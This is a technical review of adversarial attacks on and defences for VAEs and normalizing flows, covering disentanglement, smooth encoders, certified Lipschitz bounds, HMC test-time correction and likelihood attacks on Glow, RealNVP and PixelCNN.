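Labels can specify which axes a VAE should use, which avoids the problem that Locatello and colleagues identified. In *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025), Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues measured disentanglement and robustness in models trained on simulated galaxy images. They compared a beta-VAE, which used no labels, with two models that used labels for physical properties such as the galaxy's radius. Their own Aux-VAE reserves a latent dimension for each labelled property, and IDVAE uses the labels to shape the prior.

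Their disentanglement score divides each property's highest absolute correlation with any latent dimension by the sum of its absolute correlations with all the dimensions. With labels for all five properties, the average score was 0.48 for the beta-VAE, 0.65 for IDVAE and 0.88 for Aux-VAE. When they attacked 1,000 test images with the fast gradient sign method, the beta-VAE was the most vulnerable. When the labels omitted the radius and two measures of gravitational distortion, both supervised models had lower disentanglement scores and did relatively poorly under attack.

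Ganguli and colleagues attribute the beta-VAE's vulnerability to its lack of disentanglement. The order of the results fits that explanation, but the models also differ in their labels, priors and penalties (β was 10 for the beta-VAE and 5 for Aux-VAE). Omitting important labels also made IDVAE's reconstructions of clean images worse, which would lower its similarity score under attack. A single gradient step can also miss perturbations that an iterative attack would find.

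Extra encoder noise probably doesn't explain Aux-VAE's result, because the model's prior gives each labelled dimension a standard deviation of only 1/√n for n training images. With the more than 10,000 images used, that is below 0.01. Training with labels may instead have taught the encoder to ignore pixel changes that don't affect the labelled properties. If so, the labels would protect the model even if each dimension stored a mixture of those properties.

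Some disentanglement research uses "robustness" to mean something other than resistance to attack. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) ranks models partly by an "interventional robustness score", which measures whether the part of the code that represents one factor stays the same when other factors change. The score involves no adversarial perturbation, so a high value is not evidence that a model resists attacks.

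### Experiments that could separate the two claims

A useful experiment could train 50 VAEs on images with known factors, keeping the training objective and β fixed and varying only the random seed. Researchers could then run maximum-damage attacks with the same limit on pixel change and measure the damage to the reconstructed images rather than to the codes. If disentanglement itself protects a VAE, models with a higher MIG should suffer less damage, even after accounting for encoder noise, encoder sensitivity and the quality of clean reconstructions.

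With 50 models, a correlation of about 0.28 would be statistically significant. Locatello and colleagues released more than 10,000 trained models, so researchers might be able to run this test without training new ones.

Another experiment could change the alignment directly by training two VAEs with the same labels, architecture and β. The first would have to store head rotation and lighting in separate dimensions, and the second would have to store their sum and difference, each divided by √2. Both codes would contain the same information, but only the first would have a high MIG.

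If the first VAE were more robust, that would be evidence that alignment helps. If both were equally robust but harder to attack than a VAE trained without labels, the protection would come from the labels. By the rotation argument, any advantage of alignment should disappear with spherical posteriors, apart from differences in how training turns out. Repeating the experiment with spherical and diagonal posteriors would test this.

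## What other defences exist for VAEs, and which come with guarantees?

Total correlation penalties and the Seatbelt-VAE add no attacked images to training and set no limit on how far an attack can move the output. Willetts and colleagues identified two weak points, an encoder and a decoder that are too sensitive to their inputs, and other defences address one or both. Most retrain the encoder, but one leaves the model unchanged and corrects the latent code after encoding. Only one defence, which limits how much each network's output can change when its input changes, comes with a guarantee.

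### Smooth encoders

Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders* that the ELBO evaluates the encoder only at the training images, so it doesn't directly constrain the codes of slightly different images. They demonstrate this with a toy VAE that has a finite list of possible images and stores its encoder as a table with one row per image. If an image never occurs in the training data, its row doesn't appear in the ELBO and keeps its initial values. In this experiment the decoder became smooth but the encoder did not, so they blame mainly the encoder. The table exaggerates the problem, because a neural network uses the same weights for every image and training on one image also affects the codes of similar images.

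A smooth encoder trains on a second, perturbed image at every step:

1. Run PGD from a training image x to find an image x′ within a distance ε whose posterior is as far as possible from that of x, measured by Wasserstein distance.
2. Encode both images, giving codes z and z′.
3. Update the networks to raise the bound

$$\mathbb{E}\log p(x|z)+\mathbb{E}\log p(z)+\mathbb{E}\log p(z')-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|z-z'\|^2+H(z,z').$$

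Here H is the entropy of the two codes' joint distribution, and γ controls how strongly training pulls the codes together. If the posterior means are 2 apart and γ is 10, the gap adds a penalty of 20 nats. The bound has no reconstruction term for x′, so the decoder receives the same gradient as in ordinary training and doesn't learn to generate attacked images. The PGD search takes the most compute, because each iteration needs a forward and a backward pass through the encoder.

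### The autoencoding VAE

The same group then developed a defence that needs no attacks during training. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) observed in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* that an ordinary VAE may fail to recover the code of a picture its own decoder produced. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded a coloured digit, the picture drifted.

The autoencoding VAE (AVAE) penalises this inconsistency. It encodes an image as z, decodes z into a new picture, and encodes that picture as z′. Training then adds two terms to the ELBO. One is the entropy of the second posterior, which discourages the encoder from removing its noise. The other is, up to a constant,

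$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|z'-\rho z\|^2}{2(1-\rho^2)} ,$$

where the designer sets ρ close to 1. A squared distance of 1 costs 2.6 nats at ρ = 0.9 and 25 nats at ρ = 0.99. Both terms treat the decoder as fixed, so only the encoder adapts to them.

Each training step needs one more pass through the encoder and at most one more through the decoder, which takes much less computation than PGD. The method can also repair an already trained VAE without the original training data, because the decoder generates the images.

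It's less clear why the AVAE should stop an attacker, because it trains its encoder on pictures the decoder can produce, and an adversarial pixel pattern need not resemble any of them. Cemgil and colleagues acknowledge that their approach gives no formal guarantee.

### Accuracy under attack

Kuzina and colleagues (2022) collected results for both defences on ColorMNIST, a dataset of MNIST digits in seven colours. A classifier predicts the digit from the latent code, and the attacker can change each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most the stated limit. The first row comes from their own experiments and the others from the AVAE paper, so the models and test procedures may differ.

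| Model | No attack | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Smooth encoder, trained with ε = 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Smooth encoder, trained with ε = 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| AVAE | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| AVAE with smooth encoder, ε = 0.1 | 0.98 or less* | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| AVAE, self-supervised version | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.21 |

\* The exact figure in this cell is 0.97.

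The smooth encoder protects well up to the perturbation size used in training, but the version trained at 0.1 is no better than an ordinary VAE against perturbations of 0.2. Its penalty covers input changes of up to 0.1, so the latent code can still change sharply just beyond that. The AVAE loses accuracy more gradually. Combining it with the smooth encoder trained at 0.1 helped against perturbations of 0.1, but lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.25 against perturbations of 0.2.

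It is uncertain how much these defences reduce image quality. The AVAE paper reports a squared reconstruction error of about 1,370 for all the defended models, whereas the VAE that Kuzina and colleagues trained has an error of 261. Kuzina and colleagues suspect that a mistake in the two earlier papers explains much of the difference, and have contacted those papers' authors about it.

In these tests the attacker computes gradients through the defended encoder, so the attack takes the defence into account. But the experiments used only PGD, and a stronger optimiser might find perturbations that PGD misses.

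### Other adversarial training and gradient penalties

The smooth encoder is a form of adversarial training that needs no labels. *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (2022) uses a similar procedure with a different distance. It adds the following term to the VAE's loss, and PGD again finds the worst perturbed image:

$$\beta_{\mathrm{robust}}\,\max_{x'}\ \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,q(z|x')\right).$$

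Widening the posteriors changes this divergence, as it does the latent attack loss, so a model can reduce the penalty that way without becoming less sensitive. Unlike a beta-VAE, which increases the weight on the ordinary KL term, the method keeps that weight small because a larger one might make the codes less expressive.

*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) applies adversarial training to the VAEs inside image generators. It aims to keep the codes of clean images close to those of the Stable Diffusion VAE while making the codes of perturbed images more stable. It reports improvements in both generation and robustness, whereas most other defences reduce image quality.

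In 2022, Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues proposed a robust autoencoder without encoder noise and reported that it performed better in generation and robustness. This is compatible with the evidence that noise protects a VAE, because noise is only one way to make the networks smoother.

A gradient penalty avoids the PGD search by adding the squared norm of the encoder Jacobian to the loss. For small perturbations, adversarial training acts mainly on the direction that the encoder stretches most, while a penalty on the Frobenius norm acts on all directions. The penalty limits the encoder's slope only at the training images, so the encoder can become steeper a short distance away. When Camuto and colleagues tried it, their VAEs generated worse images.

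### Limiting the steepness of both networks

Good results against known attacks don't rule out a better attack. In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues therefore limit the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder. A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest M for which

$$\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|_2\le M\,\|x_1-x_2\|_2$$

for every pair of inputs. If M is 5, a change of length 0.1 can't move the output by more than 0.5. A bound based on this constant needs no first-order approximation.

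To build such a network, they use the fact that its constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. For three layers and M = 5, each layer can have a constant of 5^(1/3), or about 1.71. They make every weight matrix orthonormal, so that all its singular values are 1, and multiply each layer's output by 1.71. An iterative procedure called Björck orthonormalization replaces the matrix W with

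$$W\left(I+\tfrac{1}{2}(I-W^{\top}W)\right).$$

A singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one round and 0.995 after two. Most of training uses three rounds, and the final phase uses 50. Units that sort small groups of values replace ReLU units, which can shrink gradients and limit what this kind of network can represent.

### The certified margin

Let a be the decoder's Lipschitz constant and b the constant of the encoder's mean, and give every image the same vector of standard deviations σ. The margin has the same meaning as before, with tolerated distance r, except that the clean image's code is also random and the designer can require a probability τ other than one half. The certified margin is

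$$R\ge\frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-\tau)\left(\frac{r}{a}\right)^2-4\|\sigma\|_2^2}.$$

The proof has three steps.

1. The reconstructions lie within r of each other whenever the codes lie within r/a.
2. A perturbation δ moves the mean code by at most b‖δ‖. The noise in the two codes adds at most 4‖σ‖² to their expected squared distance, which is therefore no more than b²‖δ‖² + 4‖σ‖².
3. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the codes are at least r/a apart is no more than this total divided by (r/a)². Setting the result equal to 1 − τ and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the margin.

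Barrett and colleagues derive a second bound from the tail of a chi-squared distribution, and the designer can use whichever is larger. They also give a version for encoders whose noise depends on the image. The formula in their main text omits the square on ‖σ‖ in one place, but the proof includes it.

Their experiments used r = 8 and τ = 0.5. With ‖σ‖ = 0.1 and equal constants for the encoder and decoder, the formula certifies a perturbation norm of 0.22 for M = 5, 0.11 for M = 7 and 0.05 for M = 10. The bound depends only on values the designer sets, so these margins are known before training and apply to every input.

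The certified perturbations are small. A norm of 0.22, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, changes each pixel by about 2 brightness levels out of 255. The latent attack that Kos and colleagues ran on MNIST had a typical norm of about 2.9, about 13 times as large. The tolerance is also loose. MNIST digits have a norm of roughly 9, so a reconstruction could lose much of the digit while moving less than 8. With τ = 0.5, nearly half of the reconstructions may still fall outside the tolerance.

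Under maximum-damage attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the measured margins exceeded the certified bound in every case, and on MNIST the Lipschitz-constrained VAEs had larger average margins than a standard VAE. Much of the gap between measured and certified margins arises because the bound assumes that both networks stretch the perturbation as much as possible, which is 25-fold in total when M = 5 for each. Markov's inequality is also loose when the noise is this small, and a direct calculation with the same constants would certify about 0.32 instead of 0.22.

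A larger σ lowers the bound here, whereas it could raise the first-order margin bound of Camuto and colleagues. Because the Lipschitz constants already limit how steep the networks can be, this formula includes only the extra spread that noise adds to the reconstructions, not the smoothing it causes during training. In the experiments, the amount of noise affected the measured margin much less than the Lipschitz constants did.

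### What the guarantee covers and costs

The certificate holds for every perturbation below the stated norm, even if the attacker knows the defence. It covers the distance between reconstructions but doesn't guarantee that they show the same object. The decoder's Lipschitz constant, a, also limits attacks that change the code directly, as Lu and Chen's did. With a = 5, changing the code by 0.3 moves the reconstruction by at most 1.5. Defences that train only the encoder don't provide this protection.

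Reconstruction quality falls as robustness rises. Barrett and colleagues found that values of M between about 5 and 10 were useful. Smaller values made the reconstructions too poor, and larger values left the models about as vulnerable as standard VAEs. The constrained encoders also spread their codes far beyond the prior, so codes drawn from the prior often fell where the decoder had little training. Increasing the weight on the KL term reduced this problem.

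All these experiments used three-layer fully connected networks, usually with ten latent dimensions. They don't show how much quality a large image model would lose at the same constants.

### Correcting the code at test time

Kuzina and colleagues use the decoder to correct the encoder's mistakes, without retraining either network. Their defence moves the code towards values that give the input a higher likelihood under the decoder. An attacked image of a 7 still looks like a 7, so its likelihood is low given a code that decodes to a 2. With a Gaussian decoder of unit variance, the log-likelihood is 32 nats below its maximum when the decoded image is at distance 8 from the input, but only 2 nats below at distance 2.

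It does this by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples from a distribution through a sequence of random moves. The target is the true posterior for the attacked image, since the defender doesn't have the clean one. The version they chose, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), treats the code as a ball rolling over a landscape whose height is

$$U(z)=-\log p(x_a|z)-\log p(z),$$

where x_a is the attacked image. The procedure is as follows.

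1. Encode x_a and draw a code z from its posterior.
2. Give the code a random momentum m, drawn from a standard Gaussian.
3. Move the code in several short steps, using the gradient of U to update the momentum and the momentum to update the code.
4. Compute the total energy U(z) + ½‖m‖² before and after the move. Accept the new code if the energy has fallen. Otherwise accept it with probability exp(−increase), or keep the old code.
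5. Repeat from step 2 for T rounds, then decode the final code.

Kuzina and colleagues bound the difference between the corrected codes and the codes the encoder would give the clean image. The bound has three parts: how far the chain is from convergence, how much the attack changed the true posterior, and how badly the encoder approximates the clean image's true posterior. Running the chain for more rounds reduces only the first part.

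The defence samples codes instead of searching for the single most probable one, partly because the decoder learned from random samples and partly because randomness makes the defence harder to attack.

### Results and computing time

The table compares an ordinary VAE with the same model after correction. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 0.1. Similarity is the MSSSIM between the reconstructions of the clean and attacked images. The classifier takes the latent code as input.

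| Dataset | Similarity under attack | Classifier score, no attack | Classifier score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.70 → 0.88 | 0.90 → 0.76 | 0.08 → 0.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.59 → 0.66 | 0.78 → 0.56 | 0.00 → 0.14 |
| ColorMNIST, digit | 0.36 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 0.42 | 0.04 → 0.16 |

The correction repairs reconstructions much better than it repairs classification. On clean inputs, reconstruction error fell from 579 to 478 on MNIST, but the classifier's score dropped on all three datasets. Kuzina and colleagues' statement that performance on clean inputs doesn't decrease is therefore true of reconstruction but not of classification. The score probably dropped because the classifier was trained on the encoder's mean codes, whereas the correction gives it random samples from a different distribution. Retraining it on corrected codes might help.

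In the same experiments, Kuzina and colleagues found no consistent benefit from the beta-TCVAE's disentanglement penalty in a model with one layer of latent variables. Without correction, the beta-TCVAE's similarity was 0.70 on MNIST, the same as the ordinary VAE's, and 0.52 on Fashion-MNIST, below the ordinary VAE's. Correction improved both the beta-VAE and the beta-TCVAE, but neither then had a higher similarity than the corrected ordinary VAE on any of the three datasets. Correction also improved reconstructions from the hierarchical NVAE on MNIST and CelebA.

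Correction is slow. On MNIST, the 500 rounds used in the main experiment raised the time per image from 0.0001 to 0.05 seconds. For NVAE on CelebA, 1,000 rounds took 63 seconds per face, compared with 0.43 seconds without correction. Fewer rounds may be enough, since going from 100 to 200 brought no improvement on MNIST and ColorMNIST.

### An attacker who knows about the correction

The main experiments assume that the attacker doesn't know about the HMC correction. Kuzina and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the correction needs the decoder, which the attacker may not have. If the model is public, however, the attacker has both the encoder and the decoder.

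They also tested an attacker who runs HMC inside the attack and tries to separate the corrected codes of the clean and altered images. The reconstructions stayed about as similar as the input images, so the attack failed. When allowed very large changes to the image, the attacker succeeded only by visibly changing the digit, for example by turning a 4 into a 9.

This test may overstate the protection because the chain takes a different random path after every update, which gives the attacker noisy gradients. As with the ill-conditioned layers discussed earlier, an optimiser can fail to find a damaging perturbation even when one exists. The attacker could average the gradient over many chains, but Kuzina and colleagues leave such adaptive attacks to future work.

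The GRILL results from 2025 support this concern. When the attacker had full knowledge of a defence of this kind, GRILL did much more damage than earlier attacks, although the correction still helped.

### The main defences compared

| Defence | Stage | Guarantee | Main cost | Strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth encoder | Training | None | A PGD search at every training step | PGD on a classifier, through the defended encoder |
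| AVAE | Training, or repair of a finished VAE | None | An extra encoding of each decoded picture | PGD on a classifier, through the defended encoder |
| Lipschitz-constrained VAE | Design and training | Yes, for all perturbations below a computed norm | Poorer reconstructions | Maximum-damage attack, though the guarantee covers any attack |
| HMC correction | Test time | None that gives a usable margin | About 150 to 1,000 times the computing time at 1,000 rounds, and lower clean classifier scores | GRILL, with full knowledge of a similar defence |

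## How can an attacker change the likelihood that a flow assigns?

An attacker can make a flow assign a low likelihood to a real photograph, or assign noise a likelihood typical of ordinary data. Pope and colleagues studied both attacks, starting with a flow simple enough for them to derive the worst perturbation exactly.

### The best attack on a Gaussian

A linear flow subtracts the mean from an image and multiplies the result by an invertible matrix, so f(x) = A(x − μ). If the codes follow a standard Gaussian, the data follow a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance K = (AᵀA)⁻¹. The volume term is the same for every image, so a perturbation δ affects only the other part of the negative log-likelihood (NLL). In nats, that part is

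$$\frac{1}{2}(x+\delta-\mu)^{\top}K^{-1}(x+\delta-\mu).$$

For an image at the mean, a perturbation δ increases the negative log-likelihood (NLL) by ½δᵀK⁻¹δ, where K is the covariance matrix. Among perturbations of L2 norm ε, the one that increases the NLL most points in the direction in which the data vary least. The increase is then ε²/(2λ), where λ is the variance in that direction.

Suppose the data have two dimensions with variances 1 and 0.01. A step of 0.3 from the mean lowers the log-likelihood by 0.045 nats along the wide axis, where it covers 0.3 standard deviations, and by 4.5 nats along the narrow axis, where it covers 3.

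For an image away from the mean, the best perturbation along each principal axis i of the data is

$$\delta_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\kappa\lambda_i-1},$$

with one constant κ for all axes, chosen to give δ the norm ε. Every coordinate moves further from the mean, and the axes with the least variance get the largest share of the movement relative to their starting distance. In the example, take a point one standard deviation from the mean on both axes. The best step of length 0.3 moves it by 0.008 along the wide axis and almost 0.3 along the narrow one, and costs 7.5 nats. If all the variances are equal, the best attack moves the image directly away from the mean.

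An attacker can also look for one perturbation to use on every image. The terms that depend on the individual image cancel when averaged over the data, so the best perturbation is again along the direction of least variance.

In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the differences between them vary little. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.98. Brightening both by 0.1 lowers the log-likelihood by 0.005 nats, but brightening one and darkening the other by the same amount lowers it by 0.5 nats, about 100 times as much. An attacker can therefore greatly reduce the likelihood with a faint, fine-grained pattern.

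This sensitivity comes from fitting the data well. In the two-dimensional example, the correct flow stretches the narrow axis tenfold to give its codes a variance of 1. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, point out that the volume term rewards a flow for sensitivity to small changes in its input, which many older training penalties discourage.

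### Attacks on Glow and RealNVP

Deep flows are too complex for an exact formula, so Pope and colleagues used PGD with the NLL as the loss. To attack a real image, they raised the NLL while keeping every pixel value within ε brightness levels of the original. They ran 32 steps on each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 40 on each of 1,200 LSUN Bedroom photographs. The table gives the average NLL, in bits per dimension, for normally trained Glow models.

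| Limit ε | Glow on CIFAR-10 | Glow on LSUN Bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 320 | 15.2 |
| 8 | 2.0 million | 27.0 |

A model that treated all 256 brightness levels as equally likely would give every image 8 bits per dimension. On CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by two levels is enough to make Glow assign photographs a lower likelihood than this uniform model does.

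The figure of 2.0 million is uncertain. Pope and colleagues found that Glow's scores on CIFAR-10 varied between evaluations at limits of 8 and above, and they saw values as high as 10¹⁶. The variation was negligible at lower limits. They identified two sources of randomness, the noise added to pixels when computing the likelihood and the random initial values of some of Glow's matrices. The attacked frog described earlier scored only 150 at the same limit, so a few extreme images may also dominate the average, and a median would have been more informative.

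RealNVP was also vulnerable. At a limit of 8, its average NLL on CelebA rose from 2.9 to 14.3 after 10 steps of PGD, 17.9 after 20 and 24.9 after 50. On LSUN Bedroom it rose from 2.7 to 19.8 after 50 steps. The scores were still rising, so a longer attack would probably have raised them further.

The opposite attack starts from a noise image, with each pixel value drawn at random from 0 to 255, and lowers its NLL with 100 steps of PGD. At a limit of 8, the noise images that Pope and colleagues show scored comparably to real photographs but still looked like noise.

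### When is a changed likelihood an error?

A classifier makes an obvious error when a faint perturbation changes its label from "frog" to "truck". A change in likelihood is harder to judge. Real photographs seldom contain adversarial pixel patterns, so the perturbed image is less probable, and an accurate model should assign it a somewhat higher NLL.

Random noise of the same size is a fairer comparison. With uniform noise of up to 8 levels, Pope and colleagues measured an NLL for RealNVP of 5.8 on CelebA and 4.8 on LSUN Bedroom, compared with 24.9 and 19.8 under attack.

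However, even a correct model's likelihood can fall much more under an attack than under noise. Suppose data with 3,072 dimensions have a variance of 0.01 in one dimension and 1 in all the others. A step of 0.3 from the mean in a random direction lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.05 nats on average, while a step of the same size in the worst direction lowers it by 4.5. The difference between the effects of noise and attack is therefore not enough to show that the model is wrong.

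For a stricter test, we can work out how high the scores need to be. Suppose we draw an image from the flow and add a random whole number from −ε to ε to each pixel value. This noisy model can turn the original photograph into any attacked version with whole-number pixel values. Each of the 2ε + 1 possible changes to a value is equally likely, so the attacked image's score under the noisy model is at most log₂(2ε + 1) bits per dimension above the original's score under the flow.

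For Glow on CIFAR-10, that gives an upper limit of 5.0 at ε = 1 and 7.5 at ε = 8, compared with actual scores of 6.3 and 2.0 million. For RealNVP on CelebA, the limit is 7.0 at ε = 8, compared with an actual score of 24.9. An equal mixture of the original flow and the noisy model would raise the NLL of a clean image by at most one bit in total, or 0.0003 bits per dimension.

This combined model would be impractical because computing its likelihood means adding up contributions from a vast number of possible clean images. But it shows that a model can give photographs high likelihoods without giving their attacked versions such extreme scores.

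The attack on noise is easier to judge because a system that ranks images by likelihood would place the attacked noise image far above the attacked frog, which is wrong even allowing for the perturbation.

### Flows misjudge some images without an attack

Nalisnick and colleagues trained a small Glow on CIFAR-10 and found that it assigned higher likelihood to SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, than to CIFAR-10's own test images. The average negative log-likelihood was 2.39 bits per dimension on SVHN and 3.46 on the CIFAR-10 test set, a difference of about 3,300 bits per image. A Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST similarly assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing, and the same reversal appeared in VAEs and in PixelCNN, a model that predicts pixels one at a time. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) also reports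 this reversal for a VAE and a Glow.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute much of this to the variance of the pixel values. SVHN has roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but varies less. A Gaussian's density is highest at its mean, so data clustered more tightly around the mean can get a higher likelihood than the training data. Using a second-order approximation, they show that this should happen in any Glow model whose volume term is constant, whatever its weights. The approximation is crude, but pulling CIFAR-10 images towards grey did raise their likelihood. A uniform grey image scored 0.59 bits per dimension and a random image 15.8, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

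A high likelihood under a flow is therefore weak evidence that an image resembles the training data, which helps an attacker who wants an anomaly to pass as normal. But low variance can't explain the attack on noise images. Moving every value in such an image 8 levels towards grey lowers the standard deviation only from 74 to 67, and the image still varies far more than a photograph.

### What coupling layers learn

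Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside the coupling layers from which designers build RealNVP and Glow. A coupling layer divides its input into two parts, keeps x_a unchanged and transforms x_b into

$$y_b=\left(x_b+t(x_a)\right)\odot e^{s(x_a)},$$

where a neural network computes the shift t and the scale s from x_a. The layer is easy to invert because x_a is still available, and its volume term is simply the sum of the entries of s.

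Training favours a large s, but a large s also magnifies the code, which lowers the likelihood under the Gaussian. The layer can avoid this reduction if −t predicts x_b accurately, because little then remains to magnify. In many layers, x_a and x_b alternate in a chessboard pattern, so the network can predict each pixel in x_b from its neighbours.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that these predictions were about as accurate on images from other datasets as on the training data. For example, a RealNVP trained on images of clothing could fill in the missing pixels of a handwritten digit. The likelihood therefore depends heavily on how predictable each pixel is from its neighbors, and much less on what the image shows.

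An attacker can raise the NLL by changing a pixel that the flow predicts accurately. Suppose a layer predicts a pixel value with an error of 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies that error by 100. The code is then 1, and the volume term gains 4.6 nats. If the attacker raises the pixel by 8 brightness levels, or 0.031, the code becomes about 4.1 and the NLL rises by about 8 nats. Changing the neighbouring pixels in the opposite direction would make the prediction worse and raise the NLL further.

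The training objective does little to prevent this. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that two distributions can give the same likelihood to every training image and completely different likelihoods to other images. The flow's architecture therefore strongly influences the likelihoods of images outside the training set. They suggest that a flow may assign high likelihood to all smooth, structured images and low likelihood to slightly noisy versions of its training images, though they offer this as a conceptual picture and do not measure it.

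They also reduced the capacity of the network that computes s and t, so that it could not copy neighbouring pixels. A RealNVP trained on clothing then assigned higher likelihoods to clothing than to digits, but one trained on CelebA still assigned slightly higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CelebA. These tests used images from datasets the models were not trained on, not attacked images.

### Why the damage can grow so fast

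The Gaussian case can't explain all the results for Glow. Under a Gaussian, doubling ε can at most quadruple the NLL increase from the best attack, because the NLL is quadratic in the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, Glow's average NLL rose by 2.9 bits per dimension at ε = 1 and by 10.6 at ε = 2, which fits that limit. At ε = 4 it rose by about 317, roughly thirty times the increase at ε = 2. On LSUN Bedroom, each doubling of ε up to 8 roughly doubled the increase, so the extreme growth doesn't occur in every Glow model.

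A theorem in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) suggests a possible cause. It compares affine coupling layers, which shift and scale x_b as above, with additive ones, which only shift it. An additive layer has a maximum slope across all inputs if its shift network does. An affine layer has no such maximum, because changing x_a changes the scale that multiplies x_b, so the effect on the output grows with the size of x_b. A perturbation that produces large values in one layer can therefore make the next layer more sensitive.

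Training limits this problem only near the data. Behrmann and colleagues explain that the volume term strongly penalizes a flow for shrinking any direction almost to nothing, while the Gaussian term penalizes large codes. Both penalties apply to the training images, and an attack can move the input outside the region the penalties cover.

### When the inverse fails

A flow recovers an image perfectly from its code only in exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. If each of ten layers shrinks a direction by a factor of 10, inverting the layers multiplies a rounding error in that direction by ten billion, and ordinary single-precision numbers have only about seven digits of precision. Behrmann and colleagues call this an exploding inverse.

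In one experiment, a published Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 reconstructed 10,000 images from each of several other datasets. The reconstruction error was infinite for every image of random noise, 37% of texture images and 25% of images of places, but never for images from CIFAR-10 or SVHN. A Residual Flow, whose design limits the slope of both the flow and its inverse, had no infinite errors on any dataset.

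When the inverse fails, the change-of-variables formula no longer applies, so Behrmann and colleagues conclude that the resulting likelihoods are not meaningful. This could affect the attack on noise, which starts from the kind of image on which their Glow always failed. The low scores that Pope and colleagues obtained may partly reflect numerical breakdown instead of a high density, but they would still fool a system that relies on the computed likelihood.

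Behrmann and colleagues also used PGD to attack the inverse by maximising the distance between an image and its reconstruction. They used flows trained on CelebA with 32 brightness levels per pixel. Training such a model involves adding uniform noise within each level to make the whole-number values continuous. They kept the perturbation within the range of this noise, equivalent to about 4 levels out of 256.

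Every altered image was therefore as probable as the original under the distribution used for training, which avoids having to decide what counts as an error. The altered images looked the same as the originals, but the reconstructions from both affine models broke down completely, even though one model used a restricted scale to improve stability. The Residual Flow remained stable. The comparison was not quite equal, because the attacker could use only a rough, five-step approximation of the Residual Flow's inverse, but the limit on that flow's slope rules out this kind of failure.

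A flow's inverse explodes where the flow shrinks a direction too much, whereas the Gaussian attack on likelihood works best where the flow stretches most. A Residual Flow limits both the shrinking and the stretching, so its codes should also move less under attack, but Behrmann and colleagues measured only reconstructions, not likelihoods under attack.

### Autoregressive models and recent flows

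An autoregressive image model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the earlier ones and multiplies the probabilities to get an exact likelihood. *PixelDefend* (2017) proposed that images altered to fool a classifier have an unusually low likelihood under PixelCNN. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) confirmed this on CIFAR-10 for an attacker who ignores PixelCNN. A threshold of 4.68 bits per dimension caught 99.7% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones.

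They then attacked the classifier and the likelihood together, using PGD to minimise a loss that combined the classifier's margin for the correct label with PixelCNN's NLL. Each pixel value could change by at most 8 levels. The resulting images fooled the classifier and received higher likelihoods than the original photographs, so the same threshold caught none of them. An attacker can therefore also raise the exact likelihood that an autoregressive model assigns. Uesato and colleagues did not try to lower the likelihood of real photographs.

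Interest in flows declined around 2021 and 2022 as diffusion models improved, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026). It revived with TarFlow, a flow built from transformers that *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) introduced with state-of-the-art likelihoods, and STARFlow later extended the design to high-resolution images. TarFlow divides an image into patches and transforms each one using the patches before it. *Normalizing Trajectory Models* (2026) gives the formula as

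$$z_n=\frac{x_n-\mu(x_{<n})}{\sigma(x_{<n})},$$

where a transformer predicts the mean μ and scale σ of patch n from the earlier patches.

This resembles the coupling layer, so it likely has the same weakness. If σ is 0.01, changing a pixel value by 0.03 moves its code by 3. More accurate predictions allow a smaller σ, so a flow with better likelihoods could be easier to attack.

TarFlow's training may offer some protection because it adds a small amount of Gaussian noise to the images, which greatly improves how well the model generalises, according to *The Coupling Within* (2026). The noise adds the same variance in every direction, so it matters most where the data vary least. In the two-dimensional Gaussian example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would double the smaller variance from 0.01 to 0.02. This would halve the drop in log-likelihood caused by the worst step from the mean,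 from 4.5 nats to about 2.25. Less noise would give less protection. A limited search of the literature found no tests of TarFlow or STARFlow against likelihood attacks, but it could easily have missed one.

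## Does adversarial training make flows robust?

Adversarial training makes a flow much less sensitive to perturbations that lower the likelihood of a photograph, at least under the PGD attacks that researchers have tried. For a classifier, the method attacks each training image and teaches the network to give the attacked version its original label. A flow has no labels, so training teaches it that the attacked images are themselves probable. Pope and colleagues minimise

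$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\,-\log p(x+\delta)\right].$$

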